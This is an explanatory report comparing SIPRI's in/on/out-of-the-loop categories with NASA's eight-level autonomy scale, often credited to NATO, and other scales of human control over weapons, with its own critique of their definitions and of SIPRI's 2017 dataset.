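# SIPRI's three levels of human control over weapons, compared with the NATO and US Navy scales of autonomy

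## Why weapons are sorted by human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many weapons do only part of this on their own. A guided missile steers itself, but towards a target that a pilot chose. A ship's defensive gun may find and shoot down an incoming missile while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats therefore sort weapons by how much a human still controls, using named categories or numbered levels. They use these classifications when they argue about which weapons are acceptable and who is responsible for an attack.

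Three such schemes have different origins. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) set out the three categories of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, to inform diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The categories were already common, and SIPRI had used them in 2016. An eight-level scale that people often credit to NATO began at the US space agency NASA, where Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, devised it in 2003 for the design of a crewed spacecraft. Its link to NATO is that Williams and Scharre reprinted it in *Autonomous Systems*, a book that a NATO headquarters published in 2015. The same book contains six levels from the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research agency, which come from naval engineering. Williams and Scharre give no date or author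 for these six levels and cite only a 2008 overview from the arms company BAE Systems.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose someone fires a missile at a warship. The defenders search the sky with radar and detect an object when its echo stands out from the background. They identify it as a missile, an airliner or one of their own helicopters. They track it, measuring its position and speed to predict where it will be a few seconds later. Then someone decides whether to shoot and, if there are several threats, which to shoot at first. The ship fires, and the crew assesses the result, because a missile that is still flying needs another burst.

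Sailors at screens could do most of this, given time, but a machine can do it too. The U.S. Navy says that Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can perform its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. That is the whole sequence, with "evaluation" roughly corresponding to a crew identifying the object and reaching a decision. A navy can also let the gun do nearly every step but keep identification for a person. On the Block 1B version, the manufacturer added control stations where operators can visually track and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to RTX's *Last line of defense*.

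More often, machines take over single steps of an attack that a human still directs. In the opening chapter of the NATO book, Paul Scharre lists such steps as finding and tracking targets, aiming, ranking targets by priority, timing the shot, homing and detonation. In his example, a pilot fights an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Sensors help find and identify it, the pilot decides to engage, and the missile then homes in without further help. As of 2015, humans generally still decided whether to use force and against which particular target. Scharre notes exceptions, including the Israeli Harpy, which circles over a wide area until it finds an enemy radar and then flies into it.

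The number of automated steps is a poor guide to human control, however. A landmine does almost none of the things on the list. Boulanin and Verbruggen reduce its workings to one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the mine lies between two set values. The mine identifies targets only by weight, and it doesn't track them or check its results. Yet after soldiers have laid and armed it, no human helps choose the victim. A person did choose the target of the pilot's missile, though the missile is far more sophisticated.

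### The critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, calls two of a weapon's functions "critical". One is selecting a target, which includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. The other is attacking the target, which means using force against, intercepting, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that can do both without human intervention. Take-off, navigation and landing are not critical functions, so an armed drone that flies a whole mission by itself but fires only at targets that an operator has picked is not an autonomous weapon system under this definition.

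The US Department of Defense used very similar wording in its 2012 directive, and the definition at the head of this section takes the same approach. Other governments define these weapons differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The United Kingdom's definition covers only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard believed no machine could do at the time. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that did not yet exist. The Dutch definition covers weapons that people deploy knowing they cannot stop the attack once it has begun, so a weapon with a working abort button would not count.

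These differences matter in practice because a government that defines autonomous weapons as something nobody has built can oppose them without giving up any weapon it has or is designing. Article 36, a campaign group cited by Taddeo and Blanchard, made this complaint about the British position. The ICRC's wording has the advantage of naming tasks, so one can examine a weapon task by task. It still leaves some hard cases. Tracking, for example, counts as part of selecting a target, but a missile that tracks an aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired it has not selected anything in the ordinary sense.

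### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Another way to sort machines is by how complex their behaviour is. Here writers commonly distinguish three grades:

- An *automatic* machine responds to a stimulus in a simple, fixed way. Scharre's examples are toasters, tripwires and mines.
- An *automated* machine follows more elaborate rules, as a programmable thermostat does.
- An *autonomous* machine, in this narrower sense, works towards a goal and chooses among courses of action, so that people can foresee its general behaviour but perhaps not each move. Scharre mentions a robot that taught itself to walk.

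NATO's definitions, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, distinguish automated from autonomous systems by predictability. An automated system follows predetermined rules and produces a predictable outcome, while an autonomous system's course of action may be unpredictable.

Boulanin and Verbruggen report that some experts regard autonomous systems as just complicated automated ones, while others see a difference in kind. Andrew Williams, who wrote the NATO book's chapter on definitions, sees a difference in kind, but he acknowledges the objection that a machine might just as well be called a very complicated automatic process if engineers know how probable each of its possible outputs is. He answers that a useful self-governing system would have to learn and adapt, which makes its individual actions hard to predict. By that standard, he adds, most of the defence systems that people call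 autonomous would be better described as automatic.

The vocabulary is confusing because the same weapon can be both "automated" and "autonomous". A defensive gun that follows fixed rules is automated in NATO's terms. If it can also select and attack targets without further human input, it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. This report always uses "autonomous weapon system" in that sense, whether or not the weapon can learn or has any intelligence.

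Williams calls the difference between automatic and autonomous "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much control humans should have. The level of human control itself is what counts. The landmine supports his view, since it is a very simple machine and no one controls it. Complexity does not determine how much control a human has, but it can make a machine harder to predict and so weaken the control a human nominally has. A person who supervises a machine needs some idea of what it will do next, and several delegations at the UN talks raised predictability as a key issue as early as 2014.

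### The OODA loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, divided a decision into four steps, called the OODA loop after their initials: observe, orient, decide and act. A person takes in information, makes sense of it with the help of training, experience and habits of thought, settles on one option, and carries it out. The action changes the situation, which produces new information, and the cycle begins again.

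Boyd started from air combat. A pilot who goes through the cycle faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation while the opponent is still reacting to it, so the opponent's picture of the fight becomes less and less accurate. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the briefings that Air University Press published long after his death, Boyd (2018) called this getting "inside" the adversary's loop, and he extended the idea from dogfights to whole campaigns such as the German blitzkrieg of 1940. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the term by the mid-1970s, still described the loop as a plain sequence of four steps in 1989, and sketched it only for his last briefing, in the 1990s. The sketch puts orientation at the center because it influences both what people notice and what they choose. It also includes a path from orientation straight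 to action, for things that a trained person does without a conscious decision.

The attack on the warship fits the loop fairly well. Searching and detecting are observation, identifying is mostly orientation, firing is action, and the assessment afterwards informs the next round. Tracking belongs to two steps because it involves both measurement and prediction.

Boyd's reasoning also helps explain why armed forces give steps to machines at all. If the faster side wins, waiting for a human to read a screen and press a button is a disadvantage. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive weapons that can engage targets by themselves under human supervision, for use when missile or rocket attacks leave people too little time to respond. He also warns that when both sides shorten their loops, fighting can speed up until neither side's commanders can keep up. He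 compares the possible result to the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets.

Proud and colleagues used the loop to sort the tasks of a spacecraft's flight software, not to outpace an enemy. They chose it because its four steps were convenient categories for those tasks and because it allows for feedback, since a decision can lead to a request for more data instead of an action.

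### Levels are ranks

Williams warns against doing arithmetic with the levels of simple scales such as the Navy's. The numbers show only the order of the levels, and the distance between them has no meaning. The step from level 1 to level 2 need not equal the step from 7 to 8, and level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3.

Renumbering a scale's levels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 loses no information, because the order and descriptions of the levels stay the same. But the top level's number goes from twice the third level's to eight times. Averages change too. If two reviewers place a weapon on the second and sixth levels, the mean of the original numbers is 4, which is the fourth level, while the mean of the new numbers is 17, slightly above the fifth. Only comparisons of order, such as "higher than", are unaffected.

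NASA's scale is a partial exception, at least in its aims. Proud and colleagues gave each of the four OODA steps its own column of eight levels and tried to keep the jumps between levels roughly consistent across columns. They cautioned that a 5 for acting does not carry the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting. They also wrote a questionnaire to help designers find the right level for each task, but admitted that its scores were not yet calibrated to the scale, so a score could mainly show that one task leaned towards more autonomy than another. They proposed averaging several users' scores to reduce personal bias. This is sensible as a rough check, but it assumes equal spacing, which ranks do not have.

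A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better. Proud and colleagues objected to earlier work that treated complete autonomy as the goal of every system, and wanted designers to ask how autonomous each function should be.

### Three rules for the attacker

The level of human control matters partly because international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on attackers. Three of its rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify their targets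 and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Each rule applies to different steps of the attack. Distinction depends mainly on identifying the target. Proportionality applies to the decision to fire, and it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Precautions apply at every step, and the duty to call off an attack continues after the decision to fire, for as long as anyone can still stop the weapon.

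## SIPRI's three categories: in, on and out of the loop

SIPRI's three categories sort machines by what a human has to do, or can still do, while the machine carries out a task. They come from a project that SIPRI began in February 2016 to give diplomats at the UN talks a "reality check" on what autonomy is, which weapons already have it, and what speeds up or slows its spread. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for it. At three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, governments had used conflicting definitions, so it was unclear which weapons and which worries they were discussing.

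SIPRI planned four working papers, on the technology, economics, military use and politics of autonomy. The first, a primer on the technology that Boulanin published under his own name in December 2016, already contains the three categories. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeated them almost word for word in the full report of November 2017, published as the UN's formal group of experts on these weapons met for the first time. For that report they reviewed civilian and military literature, interviewed experts, surveyed military research projects in eleven countries and compiled a dataset of 381 military systems.

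### The definitions

Both publications define the categories as follows:

- *In the loop*, or semi-autonomous: systems that "require human input at some stage of the task execution".
- *On the loop*, or human-supervised autonomous: systems that "can operate independently" while a human oversees them and "can intervene if something goes wrong", for example in a malfunction.
- *Out of the loop*, or fully autonomous: machines that "operate completely on their own" while humans are "not in a position to intervene".

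These definitions fit any machine and any task. For an attack, the difference is easiest to see when the operator does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop waits, at least if the input it needs is an order to fire. With a human on or out of the loop, the weapon attacks, but only a human on the loop could have stopped it.

Boulanin also mentions "sliding autonomy", a term for systems that can switch between semi-autonomy and full autonomy. The level used depends on the complexity of the mission, the surroundings and, "most importantly", legal and policy constraints. With many air defence systems, the crew can choose only between having the system wait for approval of each launch and letting it fire under supervision. One South Korean sentry gun has a mode for each of the three categories. Its manufacturer originally built it to carry out every step by itself, but revised the design after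 prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes.

A category therefore describes a weapon in a particular mode at a particular time. The mode can also change without anyone choosing it. If a supervised weapon loses its radio link and keeps attacking, its operator can no longer intervene, and the weapon has gone from on the loop to out of the loop. Designers can prevent this by making the weapon shut down when the link fails.

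### Two sets of definitions

Boulanin describes classifying machines by human involvement as "a very common approach" but names no source for his three definitions. In the 2017 report, however, the chapter on existing weapons attributes the loop terminology to the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch and prints a second set of definitions in a box. These come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

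Human Rights Watch also presented the scheme as an existing one, writing that robotic weapons "are often divided into three categories". It quoted a US Air Force document in which humans were expected to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so the military was evidently already using these terms.

The labels in the two sets are the same, but the definitions differ:

| Category | Boulanin and Verbruggen | Human Rights Watch |
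|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Requires human input at some stage of the task | Can select targets and deliver force only with a human command |
| On the loop | Operates independently; a human oversees it and can intervene if something goes wrong | Selects targets and delivers force; a human operator oversees it and can override its actions |
| Out of the loop | Operates completely on its own; humans cannot intervene | Can select targets and deliver force with no human input or interaction |

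The first row matters most. Suppose soldiers launch a weapon that patrols an area and attacks any enemy radar it finds. They enter the area and the type of target before launch, and nobody approves the attacks afterwards. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, the weapon is out of the loop because no human commands it to select or attack a particular radar. Under SIPRI's, the soldiers' programming is human input, so the weapon could count as in the loop if the "task" includes these preparations.

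Boulanin and Verbruggen clearly don't intend this, since they describe such weapons as working in complete autonomy after launch. They also say that an autonomous system performs its tasks "once activated". Counting only what happens after activation gives a sensible answer here, but not in every case. A weapon might need a new search route from its operator in mid-flight, then find and attack a target by itself. It has needed human input at some stage, yet no human has chosen the target. One has to apply SIPRI's definition to selecting and attacking a target, rather than to the whole mission, to get the protection that "only with a human command" seems to promise.

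Human Rights Watch's wording is also ambiguous. In many weapons, software detects, tracks, ranks and even selects targets, and a person then decides whether to fire. Under a strict reading, these weapons don't meet the definition of "in the loop", because the machine selects targets without a human command. Boulanin and Verbruggen still count them as in the loop, which is reasonable if selecting and firing are treated as one act that only a human can complete.

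"Semi-autonomous" has another meaning in US policy. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pairs its own in-the-loop category with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which attack "specific targets or types of targets" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's category is wider because it includes "types of targets". A missile that an operator sends to find tanks could qualify even if the missile itself selects which tank to attack.

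The two texts describe the human's power over weapons on the loop differently. SIPRI gives malfunctions and system failures as examples of something going wrong. But a weapon can work exactly as designed and still attack the wrong thing, such as a civilian lorry with the same outline as a military one. The other text's power to "override" the machine's actions plainly covers this case. SIPRI's wording probably does too, since malfunctions and system failures are only examples, but it is less clear.

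Neither definition specifies how much time the human must have. Human Rights Watch addresses this elsewhere by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter. It quotes the writer P. W. Singer on an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. According to Singer, the operator has half a second to override the gun, and few operators would challenge its judgement.

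Human Rights Watch calls this gun "automatic" rather than fully autonomous because such guns follow a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. This classification is based on the complexity of the machine's behaviour. Judging by the amount of human control might have led Human Rights Watch to call the gun fully autonomous. It also worried less about these guns because they are stationary and mainly shoot at munitions, but neither fact gives the operator any more time.

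In the last row of the table, Human Rights Watch defines out-of-the-loop weapons by what they can do, whereas SIPRI describes how a machine operates. The South Korean sentry gun can fire without human input, so it falls into Human Rights Watch's third category. Its manufacturer says that all current users have set it to the in-the-loop mode, which would put it in SIPRI's first category. A ban on producing certain weapons would probably have to be based on what they can do, while someone investigating a particular shooting would want to know which mode the weapon was in.

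### Why SIPRI preferred to look at functions

SIPRI's account of autonomy follows Paul Scharre's chapter in the NATO book, which separates three dimensions that people often mix up. The first is the command relationship between human and machine, which the loop categories describe. The second is the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, which distinguishes automatic, automated and autonomous machines. The third is the kind of decision or function that the machine performs by itself. These dimensions can vary separately. A landmine, for example, has crude decision-making but is out of the loop.

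SIPRI's own study looks at autonomy in individual functions. Boulanin argues that describing autonomy as a general attribute of a system is "imprecise, if not meaningless", because the tasks the machine carries out matter most, and autonomous navigation is less worrying than autonomous targeting. People can also closely control one function of a weapon and not another, and their level of control can change during a mission.

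This approach also let SIPRI study many weapons without first deciding which of them counted as autonomous. Boulanin and Verbruggen criticize the UN's focus on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as a category, which they say had kept governments arguing over how autonomous a weapon must be to qualify. They cite the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money, since humans supervise every system to some degree.

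The functional approach keeps the loop categories but applies them to each function separately. Boulanin and Verbruggen divide autonomy into five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) and health management (such as refuelling or detecting faults). They describe the human's role in each. For example, an armed drone might fly home by itself when it loses contact but fire only on command. The human is then out of the loop for the flight home and in the loop for firing, so no single category describes the whole drone.

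The drawback is that a weapon no longer has one category. A diplomat deciding whether to accept it has several categories to consider, and somebody still has to decide which functions matter. For the law on attacks, the critical functions are the obvious choice. Boulanin and Verbruggen want governments to watch the other functions too, because better navigation or the ability to operate in swarms can also make a weapon more dangerous.

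SIPRI goes further and advises the UN talks to move away from "full" autonomy. When SIPRI launched the report, Boulanin said that autonomy would change how people interact with weapons but "never completely replace them", and that the talks should concentrate on human control. The report argues that humans will always write the programming and limit a weapon's freedom of action in some way. This is true, but people have the same kind of control over landmines, which they design and decide where to lay. It does not mean that anyone can stop a particular attack, which is the concern of SIPRI's third category. The advice is more persuasive as a suggestion about how diplomats should spend their time, especially as SIPRI's own survey found weapons that can attack in complete autonomy once launched.

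### What the dataset showed

In April 2017, SIPRI's dataset contained 381 systems, including 175 weapon systems, 195 unarmed systems and 11 that SIPRI could not place in either group. They come from twelve countries that SIPRI ranks among the largest arms producers. Autonomous movement was the most common kind of autonomy, in 277 of the 336 systems that can move, followed by autonomous targeting, in 154 systems. Far fewer systems had autonomous functions for intelligence (56), interoperability (55) or health management (42).

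Autonomy for targeting does not always include the power to attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen divide the 154 systems like this:

| What the system does | Number |
|---|---|
| Helps a human operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Helps a human operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for others, mostly as an unarmed surveillance system | 24 |

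The number of systems that could attack by themselves was therefore between 49 and 80, or about a third to just over half of those with autonomous targeting. Most of the uncertain cases were air defence systems, for which public sources did not show whether the targeting software could also fire the weapon.

The 49 are mainly supervised defences that protect ships, bases and vehicles from incoming missiles, rockets and shells. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and 63 of them had deployed more than one type.

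Other kinds of weapon that can attack by themselves were much rarer. SIPRI counted 17 models of active protection system, a device on an armoured vehicle that shoots at approaching anti-tank weapons, but only seven were in use. It also found three models of robotic sentry gun, the only weapons in the survey whose software recognised human targets. That software could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

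Loitering weapons, which circle over an area before diving at a target, were the only offensive weapons SIPRI knew of that could find and attack targets on their own. Most models worked by remote control. Only four operational models, all Israeli, could operate fully autonomously after launch, and three of them also had a mode that involved an operator.

Some of these weapons are hard to fit into the three categories. Active protection systems react too quickly for a human to approve or supervise each shot, and one German model reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. The crew can still switch the system off, but that only prevents later shots. SIPRI's definition leaves unclear whether this counts as being able to "intervene", which would put the crew on the loop.

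The labels are easy to misapply to loitering weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a "human-in-the-loop mode" in which an operator supervises the weapon and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. By their own definition, this mode is on the loop unless the operator must also approve the attack before it begins.

The numbers have other weaknesses, which Boulanin and Verbruggen mostly acknowledge. The dataset was never meant to be complete. It leaves out guided munitions, because mapping them would have been a study in itself, so it misses at least one British missile, already in service, that searches an area for a type of target. It counts models rather than individual weapons, and six of the 17 active protection systems had never entered service. Much of the information came from manufacturers, news articles and YouTube videos. SIPRI looked for three independent sources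 on each system and graded their reliability, but it could not always verify the details. The figures are good evidence that weapons able to attack by themselves were already widespread in 2017, mostly for defence, but they are more than nine years old, so they are a poor guide to how many exist today.

### From categories to numbered levels

SIPRI gave its categories names but no numbers. Birgitta Dresp-Langley, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, later turned them into numbered levels. Dresp-Langley (2021), in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, cites Boulanin and Verbruggen for a classification with three levels of AI autonomy:

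- *Level 1*, human controlled or "on the loop": a human starts and controls every step.
- *Level 2*, semi-autonomous or "in the loop": a human controls some of the steps.
- *Level 3*, fully autonomous: a human controls none of them.

SIPRI uses "on the loop" for a machine that can act by itself while a human watches. Dresp-Langley uses the same words for complete human control, which SIPRI's definitions would place "in the loop", the category for machines that need a human at some stage. Her list has no level for a machine that acts independently under supervision, although many of the defensive weapons in SIPRI's dataset work this way.

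Two years later, in *The weaponization of artificial intelligence*, Dresp-Langley (2023) used the same labels with different definitions. She credits the three "levels of increasing autonomy" to a 2021 article on drone swarms by Zachary Kallenborn, and cites SIPRI only in connection with the case for a legal ban. An in-the-loop weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, much as in the Pentagon's definition. An on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but a human can stop it, which is the usual meaning of the term. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

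The definitions are now close to common usage, but their order suggests that the semi-autonomous weapon, listed second, is more autonomous than the supervised one. By Dresp-Langley's own definitions it is less autonomous, because a human chooses its targets. Her examples also blur the boundary between in the loop and out of the loop. She classes homing munitions that search an area for pre-programmed types of target as in the loop, but loitering weapons that search an area for their intended targets as out of the loop.

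Boulanin lists "on the loop" second among SIPRI's categories, but "in the loop" is second in both of Dresp-Langley's lists. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "level 2" alone whether a weapon waits for a human decision or attacks unless a human stops it.

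## The eight-level scale credited to NATO

The eight levels come from spacecraft engineering. Proud and colleagues worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center and presented the scale in September 2003, at a workshop on measuring the performance of intelligent systems. They were developing SMART, prototype software that would monitor a spacecraft's flight and change the plan when something went wrong. During the Apollo programme, NASA had left most such decisions to people on the ground because computers were slow and had little memory. It did the same with the Space Shuttle, mainly to save money. The SMART team wanted to know which decisions to hand to a computer on the next vehicle, and how completely. They developed their own method for working this out because they found no standard one in the literature.

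NASA kept the idea of setting a level for each function. Hart's 2009 thesis, *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, describes the idea's use for a planned successor to the Shuttle.

### The link to NATO

In the 2015 NATO book, Andrew Williams credits the scale to Proud and colleagues. The headquarters of Allied Command Transformation, which plans NATO's future forces, published the book, and its commander wrote the foreword. This may explain how the scale came to carry NATO's name. But Williams and Scharre state at the front that the book's opinions and recommendations are the contributors' own and not necessarily NATO's. Williams also printed several other scales, including the Navy's, and did not recommend any of them as a NATO standard.

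If NATO had its own eight-level scale, its research reports on military robots would be a natural place to find it. A group from seven countries wrote one such report on the human factors of uncrewed vehicles. In the introduction, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory reprinted in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) discuss levels of automation but do not number them. They recommend high levels for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail, but not for changing situations such as command and control. *Robots Underpinning Future NATO Operations*, a later NATO report edited by Hlaváč and Reinštein (2018), has a chapter on lethal autonomous weapons. The chapter's illustrations are three diagrams of a human in, on and out of the loop, and none of the report's tables is a scale of autonomy.

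*Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016) proposed another set of levels a year after the NATO book came out. It was written for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany that serves NATO, and offered its levels as a possible "common baseline within NATO". NATO would have had little need for such a proposal if it had already adopted the eight levels. The scale that people credit to NATO is NASA's, though an official scale could still exist in some other NATO document.

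### Sheridan's ten levels

Proud and colleagues started from a scale that Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines from a distance, had published in 1992. It has ten levels:

1. The human does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
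6. The computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then has to tell the human.
8. The computer acts and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The NASA team noticed that levels 2 to 4 of this list are about who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 are about how the decision turns into action. Combining the two in a single list leaves no good place for a machine that gives no advice but carries out orders by itself, such as an autopilot that holds the heading a pilot has chosen.

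Sheridan had already revised the scheme in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They divided the work of any human or machine into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The functions of the SMART software fell into nearly the same four groups, which resembled the steps of Boyd's OODA loop. Proud and colleagues adopted Boyd's terms and wrote a separate set of eight levels for each step.

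### The "act" column

A system therefore gets four numbers, one each for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The column for acting is the closest to Sheridan's list:

1. Only the human can act.
2. The human acts, and the computer stands by in case of problems.
3. The computer acts after the human approves.
4. The computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a time fixed in advance.
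5. The computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a time that depends on the situation.
6. The computer acts and tells the human, who can override it afterwards.
7. The computer acts and tells the human only if the situation requires it. The human can still override it afterwards.
8. The computer acts and allows no human interaction.

For a weapon, the most important step is from level 3 to level 4. If the operator does nothing, a level 3 weapon does not fire, while a level 4 weapon fires when the time runs out.

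The veto window is the period in which the operator can still stop the weapon. The scale sets no minimum length for it, so level 4 includes both a weapon that gives its operator half a second and one that gives a minute. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in that the situation determines the length of the window, which is not necessarily shorter.

Overriding an action after the computer has carried it out makes more sense on a spacecraft than on a weapon. If flight software switches to the wrong landing site, the crew can often switch back. Nobody can call back a bullet, so for a gun the override at levels 6 and 7 can only prevent the next burst. However, the operator of a slow missile with a working abort command may have a minute or more to stop it after launch. If "execution" means the launch, this missile could be at level 6, yet its operator would have more chance to prevent a mistake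 than an operator with a half-second veto at level 4. A higher level therefore does not always mean less human control in practice.

### What the human sees

The other three columns describe how the human and the computer share the work that leads up to the action. From level 3 upwards, they also track how much the computer shows the human:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
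| 1 | Human gathers and monitors all data | Human does all analysis, prediction and interpretation | Human ranks the options without help |
| 2 | Human does this, with the computer standing by | Human does this, with the computer standing by | Human ranks them, with the computer as a tool |
| 3 | Computer shows all data, unsorted | Computer leads the analysis, human interprets | Both rank them, and the human's ranking has priority |
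| 4 | Computer shows all data and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts, human interprets | Both rank them, and the computer's ranking has priority |
| 5 | Computer shows only filtered data | Computer interprets, with the human standing by | Computer ranks them and shows all results, with reasons |
| 6 | Computer shows data in order of priority | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shorter list, with reasons |
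| 7 | Computer shows only that the program is running | Computer shows results only in situations set in advance | Computer shows a shorter list, without reasons |
| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing |

These columns matter because an operator needs good information to use a veto well. In a defensive system at level 4 for acting and level 5 for observing, the operator would have time to stop each shot but would see only the data that the computer had kept. If the computer had filtered out the signal that identifies the target as an airliner, the operator would have no reason to object. At level 3 for observing, the signal would be on the screen, though perhaps among hundreds of others.

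The name of the "decide" column is misleading for weapons, because the column covers the ranking of options. Permission to carry out the chosen option, such as authorisation for an attack, falls under "act", the last column. A targeting computer that ranks every threat by itself but waits for an order to fire would be high under "decide" and at level 3 under "act".

Proud and colleagues also group the levels into three bands. At levels 1 and 2, the human is primary and the computer secondary. At levels 3 to 5, the computer operates with human interaction. At levels 6 to 8, the computer operates independently, and the human has progressively less access to information and less power to override it. These bands are a reasonable summary for spacecraft designers. But the middle band includes both systems that wait for approval and systems that act unless someone objects, so a rule that allowed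 weapons only up to that band would permit both.

Williams points out two problems with scales of this kind. First, a system's level depends partly on how engineers divide its work into functions. Judging whether a radar contact is hostile, for instance, could count as orienting or as the beginning of deciding. Second, hardly anyone could write a separate rule for every possible combination of levels. With eight levels for each of four steps, there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096, combinations. (Williams's formula, read literally, gives 35,960, because it also counts combinations that take two levels from the same column.)

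### One system, four levels

The NASA team published sample results for 137 functions of a spacecraft. Their questionnaire gives each function two scores. The trust limit is the highest level of autonomy at which people would trust the computer, and the cost/benefit limit is the level that gives the best return on money and effort. Designers use the lower of the two, since there is little point in building a function that nobody trusts or paying for autonomy that brings no benefit.

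One set of four functions concerns a pad abort, an emergency escape for the crew while the rocket is still on the launch pad:

| Function | OODA step | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decision | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Execution | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

Rounded to whole levels, the profile is 4, 6, 6 and 7. The computer would show people all the data and highlight what is relevant. It would interpret the data and show the results, then offer a short list of options with reasons. It would start the abort without needing approval, and people could override it only afterwards. The average of the four scores is about 5.6, which is between the levels for a veto window and for automatic action. The average alone would not show how much people see or how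 little say they have before the abort begins.

The high score for execution fits the team's view that a computer may be safer when a decision has to be made in a split second. The exact figures are less reliable, because the team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire. The 4.00 for monitoring is especially doubtful, because all but one of the observing functions in the sample have the same trust limit, whatever they monitor. It probably reflects the scoring method more than anything about pad aborts.

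A military example comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO, with money from the Dutch defence ministry. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, adapted the scale, which they credit to NASA, to a fleet of uncrewed boats that patrol the sea. They built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6, and had two naval experts evaluate both in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so the researchers combined them:

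- *Observe*: the software gathers, filters and prioritises data at level 6, and the operator can call up the details.
- *Orient*: the software interprets the data at level 6, but the operator can still see unfiltered data with the relevant parts highlighted, as at level 4.
- *Decide*: the software ranks possible actions at level 4, adding reasons as at level 6, and the operator can overrule the ranking.
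- *Act*: routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, are at level 6. Safety-critical or escalatory actions are at level 4.

Splitting the last step in two is useful, because a boat that avoids a collision by itself is much less worrying than one that provokes an enemy by itself. But there is little evidence that the mixture works. Two more experts evaluated it, for a total of four people, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested its claimed benefits.

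Their description of level 4 also blurs the difference between approving an action and not vetoing it. They call the level "human-approved execution", but the boat acts either after explicit approval or when the veto window closes. An escalatory action could therefore go ahead without anyone's approval. Designers can lock critical tasks into this mode, but that doesn't prevent unapproved actions as long as the mode includes the timer. On NASA's scale, a system that acts only after approval is at level 3.

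### What NATO bodies produced instead

The NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance, produced a scale of its own in 2004. It was part of a study of whether drones could operate autonomously and safely. Williams describes its four levels:

- *Level 1*, remotely controlled: the system's behaviour depends on the operator's input.
- *Level 2*, automated: its behaviour depends on fixed, built-in functions.
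- *Level 3*, autonomous without learning: it pursues goals under a fixed set of rules.
- *Level 4*, autonomous with learning: it can change some of its rules to improve its performance, but must stay within others that it cannot change.

The group placed nearly all drones of the time at level 1 or 2. It also concluded that autonomy changes how the human interacts with the system but does not remove the human from the loop.

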